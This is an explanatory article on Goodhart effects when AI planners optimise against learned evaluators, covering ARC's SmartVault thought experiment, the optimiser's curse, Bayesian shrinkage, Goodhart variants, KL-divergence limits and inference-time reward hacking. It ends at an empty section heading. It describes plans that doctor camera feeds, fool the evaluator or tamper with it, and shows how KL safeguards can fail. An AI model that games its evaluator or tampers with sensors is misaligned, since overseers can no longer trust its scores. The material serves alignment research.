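# Goodhart effects when a planner optimises against a learned evaluator of its plans

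## The planner, the predictor and the reporter

Some artificial intelligence systems choose what to do by searching. A planner proposes many plans, each a sequence of actions, an evaluator scores each plan, and the system carries out the one with the highest score. In the systems discussed here, the evaluator is a learned model, usually a neural network fitted to examples of good and bad results. In older chess programs, programmers wrote it by hand. Learned models make mistakes, so some plans score above their true value, which is what they would be worth if the system carried them out.

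Search makes the evaluator's mistakes more harmful. Suppose the evaluator badly overrates one plan in a thousand. A planner that picked at random would choose an overrated plan about once in a thousand tries. A planner that searches ten thousand plans will encounter about ten overrated ones, and if those outscore all the sound plans, it will almost always choose one of them. The system then carries out a harmful plan that the evaluator scored highest.

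This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy for a goal stops being a good measure of it once people optimise for the proxy. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. *Goodhart’s Law*, a 2022 entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a university that promotes researchers by their number of papers. Some researchers respond by publishing flawed work in poor journals or by splitting one paper into three.

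Unlike the researchers in the university example, who know what they are doing, a planner can exploit its evaluator without intending to. "Exploitation" here means only that the planner selected a plan because the evaluator overrates it, and a simple loop that tries every sequence of actions can do that. A "Goodhart effect" is the resulting weakening or reversal of the link between score and true value.

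### The SmartVault

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems do what people intend. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a thought experiment that they call a simplified caricature. A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators (devices that move or switch something). The right combination of actuators can stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI operates them.

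Suppose a thief has entered the vault, and one possible plan is to shut the inner door, cut the lights and open a trapdoor by the pedestal. The plan passes through the system as follows.

1. The planner puts the plan forward as one candidate among many. At this stage it is only a list of commands to actuators.
2. The predictor, a learned model of consequences (also called a world model), takes in two things: the stream of images from the camera so far, and the list of commands. Its output is a forecast of what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those commands. Here the forecast is a video in which the thief drops out of sight and the diamond stays on its pedestal.
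3. A judgment of the forecast turns it into a score. People can supply this judgment by watching the predicted video and rating it. Christiano and colleagues would then train a further model to predict the human ratings, so that the search can score far more plans than people could ever watch.
4. The planner compares this score with the scores of the other candidates. If it is the highest, the trapdoor opens.

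Nobody has judged the commands themselves. Many of the candidate sequences are much too complicated for a person to follow, but a video of a diamond on a pedestal is easy to rate. The design is attractive because it can find and use defences that no human guard would have thought of or could have checked.

It is also where the design fails. Another complicated sequence might end with a fake on the pedestal, or with a doctored camera feed and no diamond in the room. The predicted video looks the same as the video for a plan that really protects the diamond, so both plans get the same rating and the search does not favour the one that works.

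Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras, but they do not rely on them. Some plans might be too sophisticated for any number of sensors to catch, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it is in an unstable position. People could also refuse to build systems that select plans they cannot understand, but if such systems work very well, someone will probably deploy them anyway.

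The report's own approach starts with the predictor's internal workings. It supposes that the predictor first works out what is happening and then produces the video. The predictor can accurately forecast what a doctored camera will show only if the first stage represents the tampering in some form. The report works this through for a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows that mark what depends on what. The predictor fixes the variables for the video so far and for the actions, computes probabilities for all the others, and reads off the rest of the video. If it forecasts a diamond on screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in those probabilities. The report concedes that real networks are messier and uses the Bayes net as a test case that a good method should at least pass.

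So ARC adds a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which shares the predictor's first stage and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Its training answers come from easy scenes, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell everything that happened. The trained reporter might be a "direct translator", which puts the predictor's own information into human terms, or a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person would reach from the video. The two behave identically on the easy scenes but can differ on hard ones.

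Here, "reporter" means any learned part that reads the predictor's output or internal state and returns a verdict on the predicted outcome, which is slightly broader than ARC's usage. It includes the model of human ratings in step 3 and reward models, the networks that developers train to score a language model's answers. The predictor and reporter together make up the evaluator.

### Tampering with the camera, and with the evaluator

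A planner that selects plans using its present evaluator gains nothing from a plan to break into the computer that runs the reporter and make it approve everything, although it is natural to fear such an attack on the evaluator.

This is because the system scores a plan before carrying it out. Suppose it scores its candidate plans at nine o'clock, and one of them would rewrite the reporter at noon. The predictor forecasts an afternoon with a rewritten reporter and, perhaps, no diamond, and the nine o'clock reporter evaluates that forecast. The rewritten reporter's output is only part of the predicted afternoon and adds nothing to the score. The plan could still win if the nine o'clock reporter overrated afternoons of that kind, but any other overrated plan could win the same way.

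The camera is different because its images are part of what the evaluator judges. A plan that tampers with the camera changes the forecast video and therefore the score at nine o'clock. The argument also depends on when the scoring happens. If engineers train a planner on scores that arrive after it has acted, a plan that corrupts the scoring can be rewarded.

Removing the planner's motive to tamper with its evaluator does not correct the evaluator's existing mistakes. Suppose the answer key to a multiple-choice exam is wrong on one question, and a candidate may submit every possible answer sheet and keep the one with the highest mark. That sheet will contain the wrong answer to that question, even though the candidate never changed the key and need not know about the error. Similarly, a planner tries different plans without changing the evaluator and returns the one that scores highest.

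### Splitting the error in two

A plan can score too high for two quite different reasons, and a little algebra separates them. Let F be the outcome that the predictor forecasts for a plan and A the outcome that would actually follow. F covers the whole situation as the predictor's internal state represents it, off-camera facts included, and so it is more than the video. Let V be the value an outcome really has, and R the score the reporter gives it. The plan's score is then R(F) and its true value is V(A). Adding and subtracting V(F) gives

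**R(F) − V(A) = [R(F) − V(F)] + [V(F) − V(A)]**

The first bracket is the reporter's error on the predicted outcome, and the second is the loss from predicting the wrong outcome. The equation is an identity, so it holds for every plan and every evaluator, whichever bracket is larger.

To put numbers in, let an outcome be worth 1 if the owner still has the diamond and 0 if not.

In the *photograph plan*, the vault lowers a printed picture of the pedestal in front of the camera while the thief takes the diamond. The predictor's internal forecast is correct and includes both the picture and the empty pedestal. The reporter, which was trained on ratings of videos, returns a score of 1 for an outcome worth 0, so the whole error comes from the reporter and is in the first bracket.

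In the *gate plan*, the vault drops a steel gate across the only exit. The gate held in every scene the predictor was trained on, but none of those scenes included a cutting torch, which this thief has brought. The predictor forecasts that the thief will be trapped and the diamond will be safe, and the reporter correctly gives that outcome a score of 1. The thief actually cuts through the gate and leaves, so the whole error is now in the second bracket.

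| Plan | Score R(F) | Value of the forecast outcome V(F) | True value V(A) | Reporter's error | Loss from the wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Photograph, but the thief trips on the way out | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The planner receives only the score, so it cannot distinguish the first two rows. The last row shows that comparing scores with results can miss errors in an evaluator. The predictor forecast a theft, the reporter did not report it, and the theft failed by luck, so the score was exactly right even though the predictor and the reporter were both wrong.

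Forecasts are usually probabilities, and the split still works if V(F) is the average value over the forecast and V(A) is the average over what could really happen. If the predictor gives the gate a 90% chance of holding, the real chance is 60%, and the reporter accurately reports 0.9, then the evaluator overrates the plan by 0.3, and the whole error comes from the predictor.

Measuring the reporter's error on the forecast F tests it only on the input it receives. The same total could also be split by measuring the reporter's error on the actual outcome A, but the reporter never receives A, because the outcome has not happened yet when the planner chooses.

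The choice also matches how each fault could be repaired. In the photograph plan, the system already contains the information that the diamond is gone, and a better reporter would report it. ARC set out to solve this case. In the gate plan, no part of the system contains that information. Even a perfectly faithful reporter would answer that the diamond is safe, because the predictor's state represents it as safe.

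A predictor could forecast every video frame correctly and still make the second kind of error, for example by being wrong about where the diamond is. Training checks the predictor against what the camera later shows, but F includes much that no camera shows.

### Where the question arose

A February 2022 post on an online forum for alignment research discussed that last possibility. It argued that a full solution to ARC's problem might not be enough to locate the diamond, since an efficient predictor could stop tracking the real diamond once the diamond no longer affected the sensors.

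In the comments, one participant objected to any design with a separate planner, because the planner might have information about its own plan that the predictor lacks. Another asked what would push the planner towards bad plans if it simply selects by the reporter's verdict. This commenter assumed a conservative reporter, which approves an outcome only when it has strong grounds and otherwise rejects it or abstains. The commenter asked whether the problem might then be "Goodhart's curse", the tendency of a search to settle on whatever its evaluator overrates, with the search exploiting errors in the predictor's understanding of the situation because it can no longer exploit the reporter.

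In terms of the split, the commenter was asking what happens when caution keeps the first bracket at or below zero. The second bracket does not contain R, so reading the forecast more carefully does not shrink it, and the search can still find plans like the gate plan. The algebra does not determine whether a reporter could be cautious enough to reject such plans anyway, or how many good plans it would reject with them.

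The exchange did not settle the question either. The first participant replied that they had never intended plans to be selected by the reporter's verdict. In their design, human raters consult the reporter to understand what a proposed plan would do, and their feedback then trains the planner. Selection therefore happens during training instead of when a plan is chosen. But the raters still depend on the predictor's forecast, so if the planner happens to propose something like the gate plan, they will rate it highly and the planner will learn to propose similar plans.

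## Why the top-scoring plan disappoints: the optimiser's curse

The photograph plan and the gate plan each won because of a particular fault in the evaluator. But an evaluator whose only errors are random noise that averages out to zero still tends to overrate the plan it scores highest.

Smith and Winkler's decision analysis paper *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) illustrates this with three options that are all worth nothing. The estimates of their values have normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the top option therefore expects 0.85 and gets nothing. Because the options are equally valuable, the highest estimate is the one with the largest error, and the largest of three errors is usually positive.

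The optimiser's curse is the general version of this result: even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that does not rely on the bell curve. It compares the option with the highest estimate, the winner, with the option that is really best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The errors don't affect which option is best, so the best option's overestimate averages zero, and the winner's must average zero or more. The winner's overestimate averages exactly zero only if the best option always wins.

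The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because noise then changes the winner less often. If the true values of the three options lie one unit apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the winner by 0.54 on average. At three units apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, which fixed a simulation error that had understated the effect (the original gave 0.22 for the one-unit case).

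Oil companies ran into a version of this problem much earlier. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces it to a 1971 article about auctions for drilling rights by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield. Several companies estimate the value of the same tract, and the one with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has usually overestimated the oil. A planner also selects the highest of many estimates, though its estimates come from one evaluator scoring different plans. Thaler cites a study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, issued between 1954 and 1969, in which 62% of the leases were dry and only 22% made a profit. Another analysis of the same sales used different assumptions and found that the firms made money overall, though 12 of 18 frequent bidders would have earned more by bidding less. In 1984 J. Richard Harrison and James March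 studied the gap between the results decision-makers expect and those they get, which they called "postdecision surprise".

### How much of the winning score is real

Plans usually differ in true value, so a high score is due partly to the plan's true value and partly to lucky error. Suppose the plans' true values are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, and the evaluator's errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation e. Suppose also that the errors are independent of each other and of the true values. The scores then have standard deviation w = √(s² + e²).

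The formulas also need κ, the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an integral for it, which for the maximum reduces to n∫xΦ(x)ⁿ⁻¹φ(x)dx, where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. κ is 0.85 for three draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. For the winner among n plans:

- **expected score = m + κw**
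- **expected true value = m + κs²/w**
- **expected overestimate = κe²/w**

So a fraction s²/w² of the winner's lead over the average plan is real, and the rest is error. In the three-option example, s is zero, so the whole lead is error.

Take a hundred plans with m = 0 and both standard deviations equal to 1. The winner's expected score is 3.55 and its expected true value is 1.77, so half of the score is error. Even so, a randomly chosen plan would be worth 0 on average, and a perfect evaluator would find one worth 2.51. The planner gets about 70% of the possible benefit from an evaluator that is as noisy as the plans are varied. With a thousand plans the true value rises further, to 2.29. The planner is disappointed, but the search has done no harm, and more of it still helps. (Errors with heavier tails than the bell curve can behave very differently.)

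*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tests this model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the language model proposes four rewrites, and the loop keeps the best-scoring one if it beats the current instruction on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored the candidates on 600 other questions. They used one part of this set to choose a winner and another to measure its real quality, then compared the winner's lead over its rivals on the two parts. Across nine settings, the formula's predictions of what fraction of the lead was real were off by 0.064 on average. When 16 questions decided the winner, only 1% to 51% of its measured lead was real.

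In a separate pre-registered experiment, the loops used one small set of questions from start to finish. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. As the formulas predict, the curse shrank when the evaluator was more accurate, but the extra accuracy took sixteen times as many evaluations.

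### When the winner is worse than a random plan

*The optimizer's curse*, a July 2026 post on a statistics blog, argues that the "curse" is over-optimism, not bad decisions. This is true when the evaluator is equally reliable about every plan, but it can be false when the evaluator is much less reliable about some plans than others.

Suppose the vault's planner has a hundred candidate plans. Ninety are familiar, such as locking the doors or calling the police. Each is worth 1, and the evaluator's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other ten are long sequences of actuator commands unlike anything in the training data. Each is worth −2, and the evaluator's errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. The evaluator is unbiased on every plan. A plan picked at random is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 on average.

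The best-scoring familiar plan typically scores about 1 + 0.5 × 2.47 = 2.2, where 2.47 is κ for ninety draws. To beat that, an exotic plan needs an error of at least 4.2, or 1.4 standard deviations. Each exotic plan has about an 8% chance of such an error, so the chance that at least one of the ten has one is about 56%. The chosen plan's value therefore averages 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × (−2), or about −0.7, while its score averages about 3.1.

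The planner would do better to pick a plan at random, because the search favoured the plans with the noisiest scores, which were the bad ones.

*Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* shows the same reversal in a search over a landscape that is noisy in some places. As the number of samples grew, the average true value of the selected option fell, eventually below that of a random choice. In the vault example, a planner with a thousand candidates in the same proportions would pick an exotic plan more than 99% of the time.

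The search is harmful only if the plans with the noisiest scores are also worse than the rest. If the exotic plans were also worth 1 each, the planner would lose nothing by choosing them, however noisy their scores. But exotic plans seem likely to be worse in a vault, where most long sequences of untried commands would protect nothing and some would do damage.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy: combine each estimate with a prior, which is a distribution describing what the options are likely to be worth before anyone evaluates them. The planner then ranks plans by their posterior means, the average true value of each plan given both the prior and the scores. With bell curves, this takes a simple form:

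**revised score = m + [s²/(s² + e²)] × (score − m)**

The formula pulls every score towards the prior mean m, and pulls harder when the error e is large. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the example with equal standard deviations, it cuts the winner's score from 3.55 to 1.77, which is the winner's average true value.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that, if the prior and the error sizes are right, a planner that picks the plan with the highest posterior mean has no disappointment on average, and chooses at least as well on average as one that picks the highest raw score. The posterior mean is the plan's average true value given everything the planner has seen, so picking the highest one adds no bias.

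To apply this to the vault, suppose the planner's designers don't know that exotic plans are bad, only that the hundred plans have an average value of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.9, and how noisy the evaluator is on each group. A familiar plan's score then keeps 76% of its distance from 0.7, and an exotic plan's score keeps only 8%. The best familiar plan's score shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.9, while an exotic plan's score of 5 shrinks to about 1.1. An exotic plan would need a score of nearly 15 to win, which practically never happens, so the chosen plan is worth 1.

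The revised score of 1.9 is still too high for a plan worth 1, because a single bell curve is a poor description of plans that come in two kinds. The planner makes the right choice even though its prediction is wrong. It does so because the designers knew which scores to distrust, and the result changes quickly if they are mistaken about that:

| What the designers assume about errors on exotic plans | How often an exotic plan wins | Average true value of the chosen plan |
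|---|---|---|
| No correction at all | 56% | −0.7 |
| Same as on familiar plans | 56% | −0.7 |
| Standard deviation of 1 | about 33% | about 0 |
| Standard deviation of 3 (correct) | almost never | 1 |

The second row matches the first because shrinking every score by the same fraction leaves the ranking unchanged. The planner predicts a lower value for the top-scoring plan but still carries it out.

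### Is Goodhart's law a solved problem?

Some writers on AI alignment argue that statisticians solved the problem of Goodhart's law decades ago with this remedy. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the solution "rather straightforward". One reader replied that it was not obvious which prior to use.

The planner needs a prior and an error size for each plan, and both are hardest to get for exotic plans. Designers can measure the evaluator's errors on familiar plans by carrying some out and comparing the results with the scores, but nobody has carried out the exotic ones. *AISC team report*, by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, objects that the best-looking actions usually lie away from the region where designers have much data about true value, so the agent has to rely heavily on its prior beliefs about the evaluator's reliability.

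In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning beats "regressional" Goodhart, the kind caused by noise in the measure. He now thinks it does not fully beat even that kind.

Hu and Tang tested this remedy by estimating a prior from pilot runs and letting the loop accept a rewrite only if its posterior mean and its measured gain were both positive. Over 32 pairs of complete runs, this rule ended 2.1 percentage points below the simple rule of keeping whatever scored better, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.06). On maths word problems, where the prior came from a single pilot run, the Bayesian rule was significantly worse. The same calibrated thresholds had improved isolated decisions on fresh questions, but these loops reused their questions, which breaks the formula's assumption that errors are fresh each round. The experiment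 is therefore weak evidence against shrinkage for a planner that makes one choice, and stronger evidence that estimated priors can fail when a search reuses its evaluator.

### Accurate models that promise false gains

Systematic error is harder to correct than the noise discussed so far, because more data does not remove it and the usual checks can miss it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study organisations that fit a model to past data, use it to choose a policy, and then use a model again to estimate how much the policy will help. In a sample of 55 *Management Science* papers that follow this pattern, 53 estimated the benefit from a model. Of these, 35 used the same model that had chosen the policy, and 25 defended the estimate by citing the model's accuracy.

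A small example shows why accuracy is not enough. Suppose an optimiser sets a dial between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the setting goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops steeply to 0 at a setting of 1. An analyst with unlimited, noiseless data from random settings fits a straight line through the origin and gets a slope of 0.995. The line is very close to the truth almost everywhere, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.06. The optimiser then picks 1, where the line is highest. The model predicts a benefit of 0.995 there, but the true benefit is 0.

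The model is misspecified, meaning it cannot represent the true relationship. The data had no noise, so the analyst would fit the same line to a second sample, and comparing the model with another trained on separate data would not reveal the problem.

Shrinkage does not help here either. With unlimited data, a Bayesian analyst who considers only straight lines would become certain of the slope. The estimated error e would then be zero, so the formula would leave the prediction at 0.995 and a penalty for uncertainty would subtract nothing. Shrinkage would work only if the analyst's prior included curves that fall near the end, and a planner searching a large space of plans would need a similarly broad prior for every region it might reach.

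Bastani and colleagues also show that a model may fail in the same way even if it can represent the truth. In their example, a personal trait affects employment equally everywhere, but almost all past refugees went to city B. With so few people in city A, it is hard to tell from the data whether the trait matters everywhere or only in city B. Ridge regression, a common method that keeps coefficients small for stability, splits the effect evenly between a general term and one specific to city B. Its predictions for city B are accurate, but it understates the trait's effect in city A. The optimiser therefore sends people with low values of the trait to city A, where the model wrongly predicts that they will do better.

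They then simulated a real application, matching refugees to American cities by predicted employment. In the simulation, no assignment could raise expected employment. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and optimised the placement of 1,000 more across 43 locations. Using the prediction and evaluation methods of an influential 2018 study, they estimated gains of around 60%, all of them false. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains. The simulation showed that the usual evaluation can show large gains even when none exist. Bastani and colleagues point out that this does not mean the real matching schemes fail.

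Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied with real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, re-evaluating the assignments from their 2018 study with a method that does not rely on model predictions. The method uses only refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. The original model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7%. The model-free estimate was 14.2 points, and an estimate combining the two methods was 9.6. They found no sign that the curse had produced the original result, and suggest that their models may have understated the differences between locations, which would offset the curse.

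The reply is good evidence that a biased model is not always over-optimistic. It is weaker evidence about the size of the gain, because the 95% interval around the model-free estimate runs from −0.4 to 28.8 points. Grouping the smallest locations together gave larger estimates, with intervals that exclude zero.

This kind of check also requires some past decisions to match the ones the optimiser now selects. The refugee agency had sent people to every location for reasons largely unrelated to their job prospects, so the record contained real outcomes for many of the algorithm's choices. A vault that has never run a particular sequence of actuator commands has no recorded outcome for that sequence.

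## When more search makes the real outcome worse

If an evaluator's errors follow the same bell curve for every plan, searching harder always improves the real outcome, though by less than it raises the score. With other kinds of error, searching harder can improve the outcome up to a point and then make it worse. Finding that point requires measuring how hard the planner searches.

### Measuring how hard a planner searches

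The simplest measure of search is the number of candidate plans, n. In "best-of-n" selection, the planner draws n plans from its proposal distribution (the plans it would produce without any selection) and carries out the one with the highest score. Many other planners don't select this way. Some choose at random with a preference for high scores, and others are networks trained to produce high-scoring plans. To cover these planners too, researchers also measure how far the selected plans have moved from the proposal distribution.

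The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each plan, divide the probability that the planner selects it by the probability that it would propose it, and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the plans the planner selects. It is zero if the planner doesn't select at all. For best-of-n selection, the standard formula is

**KL = log n − (n − 1)/n**

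The derivation ranks every plan the planner might propose from 0 to 1 by score. A single proposal is equally likely to have any rank u, while the rank of the best of n proposals has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best-of-n plans gives the formula. The result is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 for 16 candidates and 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.909 for a thousand, so about sixty times as many candidates move the planner only about three times as far.

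Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. If a planner has two possible plans and proposes each half the time, its KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, however many candidates it draws. The formula is accurate when the planner is unlikely to propose the same plan twice, which is usually true of long action sequences.

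### Four ways for the score and the true value to come apart

The effect of a given amount of search depends on why the score and the true value differ. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes, expanding on an earlier list by Garrabrant.

The regressional variant is the optimiser's curse, which comes from noise in the scores. Suppose the vault's planner compares a hundred orders in which to lock the doors. The highest-scoring order has a predicted 99% chance of keeping the diamond safe, but its real chance is 93%. The search has still helped, because a typical order has a real chance of 85%.

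The extremal variant appears when the planner selects plans unlike those the evaluator learned from. Suppose a clamp holds the diamond on its pedestal, and in every training scene a tighter grip made theft less likely. The planner chooses the tightest grip the motor can produce, and the diamond shatters. The evaluator fails here because the world behaves differently past a threshold. It can also fail because it is too simple, like the straight line fitted to the dial's benefits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and argues that the extremal variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger.

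Causal Goodhart effects occur when a planner acts on something that merely accompanies the goal. The diamond was usually safe on nights when the alarm stayed silent, so the evaluator gives high scores to futures with a silent alarm, and the planner cuts the alarm's wire. Someone who only picked out quiet nights from the records would usually have found nights when the diamond was safe. The photograph plan is another example, since it changes the camera's image without protecting the diamond.

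In the adversarial variant, another agent with different aims exploits the evaluator. For example, a thief learns that the evaluator gives high scores to plans that open the doors for firefighters. She sets off the smoke detector and arrives in a firefighter's uniform, and the evaluator gives the plan to let her in the highest score.

Of the four Goodhart variants, only the adversarial one needs an opponent, so a vault could suffer the other three without anyone trying to fool it. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, and causal effects need someone to intervene in the world, which a planner does whenever it carries out a plan. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about.

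### The turning point

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, give an exact condition for when further search starts to hurt. It applies to a planner that selects each plan with a probability proportional to its proposal probability multiplied by e^(η × score). At η = 0 the planner ignores the scores, and as η grows it concentrates on the top-scoring plans. They prove that

**rate of change of average true value with η = covariance of score and true value among the plans now selected**

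Raising η slightly shifts weight from plans that score below the current average to plans that score above it. More search therefore raises the average true value only while score and true value are positively correlated among the plans the planner currently favours.

The correlation between score and true value can be very different among selected proposals than among unselected ones. Suppose half of the proposals do nothing and have a score and a true value of 0. Nearly all the rest lock the doors and have a score and a true value of 1. One proposal in a thousand floods the building and has a score of 3 but a true value of −3.

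| Search strength η | Share of flooding plans | Average score | Average true value | Correlation among selected plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 1.3 | 2.1% | 0.83 | 0.71 | about 0 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.54 | −0.73 |
| 3 | 44% | 1.84 | −0.77 | −0.97 |

A little search mostly replaces useless plans with door-locking ones. Once few useless plans remain, further search mostly replaces door-locking plans with plans that cause floods. An engineer who tested the evaluator on random proposals would find a correlation of 0.93 and no sign of this problem.

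For best-of-n selection the condition is almost the same, except that the logarithm of the plan's score rank replaces the score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways the true value can change as search grows: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. In one experiment they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and used a score equal to the true value except among the top-scoring answers, where they made higher scores correspond to lower true values. As search grew, the true value of the selected answer rose and then fell.

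Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the best-of-n curve changes direction at most once, but the theorem is too general. Suppose plans are worth 1 if their scores rank between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. The chosen plan's average true value is then 0.49 with one candidate, 0.90 with ten, 0.10 with a thousand and almost 1 with a hundred thousand. The curve changes direction at most once if true value plotted against score rank also does. Without that assumption, testing a few search strengths cannot rule out a later reversal.

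Bakshi and Bose found several of these curves in simulated robot tasks, where a planner chose actions using a scorer trained on comparisons between pairs of movements. In the window-opening task, search always helped, raising the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392. In the drawer-opening task, best-of-n selection with a scorer trained on 500 comparisons did worse than a single unselected action when it chose from 16 or more candidates (530 against 755). With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat the single action at every number of candidates they tried.

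### Light and heavy tails

Whether scores still correlate with real outcomes among the highest-scoring plans depends largely on how common extreme evaluator errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a familiar example, whereas bell curves have light tails.

Suppose the plans' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator's errors are independent of them, with the same mean and standard deviation. In one case the errors are also normally distributed, and in the other they follow a rescaled Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. The table gives the average true value of a plan with a given score in each case.

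| Score | True value, bell-curve errors | True value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

If the evaluator's errors follow a bell curve, half of any score reflects the plan's real value, on average. But when errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely belongs to an ordinary plan with a huge error, so the best plans are those with moderately high scores. Heavy tails also make extreme scores far more common. A score above 10 occurs about once in 4,500 plans, compared with about once in a trillion for bell-curve errors.

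*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for a planner that accepts any plan scoring above a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the evaluator's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted plans returns to that of the original proposals. If the error is independent but has a light enough tail, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted plans grows without limit.

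El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar conclusion by studying the correlation between score and true value within the top-scoring fraction of options. With bell-curve errors, this correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly. With errors that have a thicker power-law tail than the true values, it can become negative. As a rough limit for such cases, they suggest selecting no more narrowly than the top 49% if the overall correlation is 0.9, and the top 14% if it is 0.99. Safely taking the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be too cautious, since it would allow no selection at all in the heavy-tailed example above, where selection helps until scores reach about 3.

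### Why a limit on KL divergence can fail

One safeguard is to keep the planner close to its proposals. Developers often do this when they train a language model to score well with a reward model, by penalising the KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that the safeguard can fail if the scores have a heavy tail. In that case, for any average score and any KL limit above zero, some way of selecting plans reaches that score within that limit.

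A planner can raise its average score while staying close to its proposals by occasionally choosing a plan with an extreme score. In the heavy-tailed example, suppose the planner follows its proposals most of the time, but with probability 1/t it picks a plan that scores above t. Such plans score about 1.5t on average, so the average score rises by about 1.5 whatever t is. But the KL divergence from the proposals shrinks as t grows, from 0.52 for t = 10 to 0.10 for t = 100 and 0.014 for t = 1,000. With t = 10,000, picking these plans ten times as often (with probability 10/t) raises the average score by 15 at a KL divergence of only 0.02. The average true value barely changes, because almost all of the gain in score is evaluator error.

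This cannot happen when the errors are normally distributed. Raising the average score by 1.5 would then require a KL divergence of at least 0.56. If the KL divergence were limited to 0.1, the average score could rise by at most 0.63, and half of that gain would be real.

Kwa and colleagues proved that these ways of selecting exist, but did not show that training would find them. They think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the KL divergence would more likely grow as well, which might allow true value to rise. A reward with an upper bound would prevent the problem but can cause others. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

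Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of a plan's true value can waste a search, but they do not make its result worse than an average proposal. That happens only if errors tend to be larger on bad plans, as with the exotic plans in the vault. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for every true value, but its tail is heaviest for the worst options. As selection grows stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit.

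Light tails offer no guarantee either if the error depends on true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard bell curve. The evaluator is exactly right about plans worth less than −1 or more than 1, and makes bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the rest. The highest scores then go to mediocre plans with lucky errors, and the selected plan's true value levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre plans the search still favours the better ones.)

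### The rise and fall in reward models

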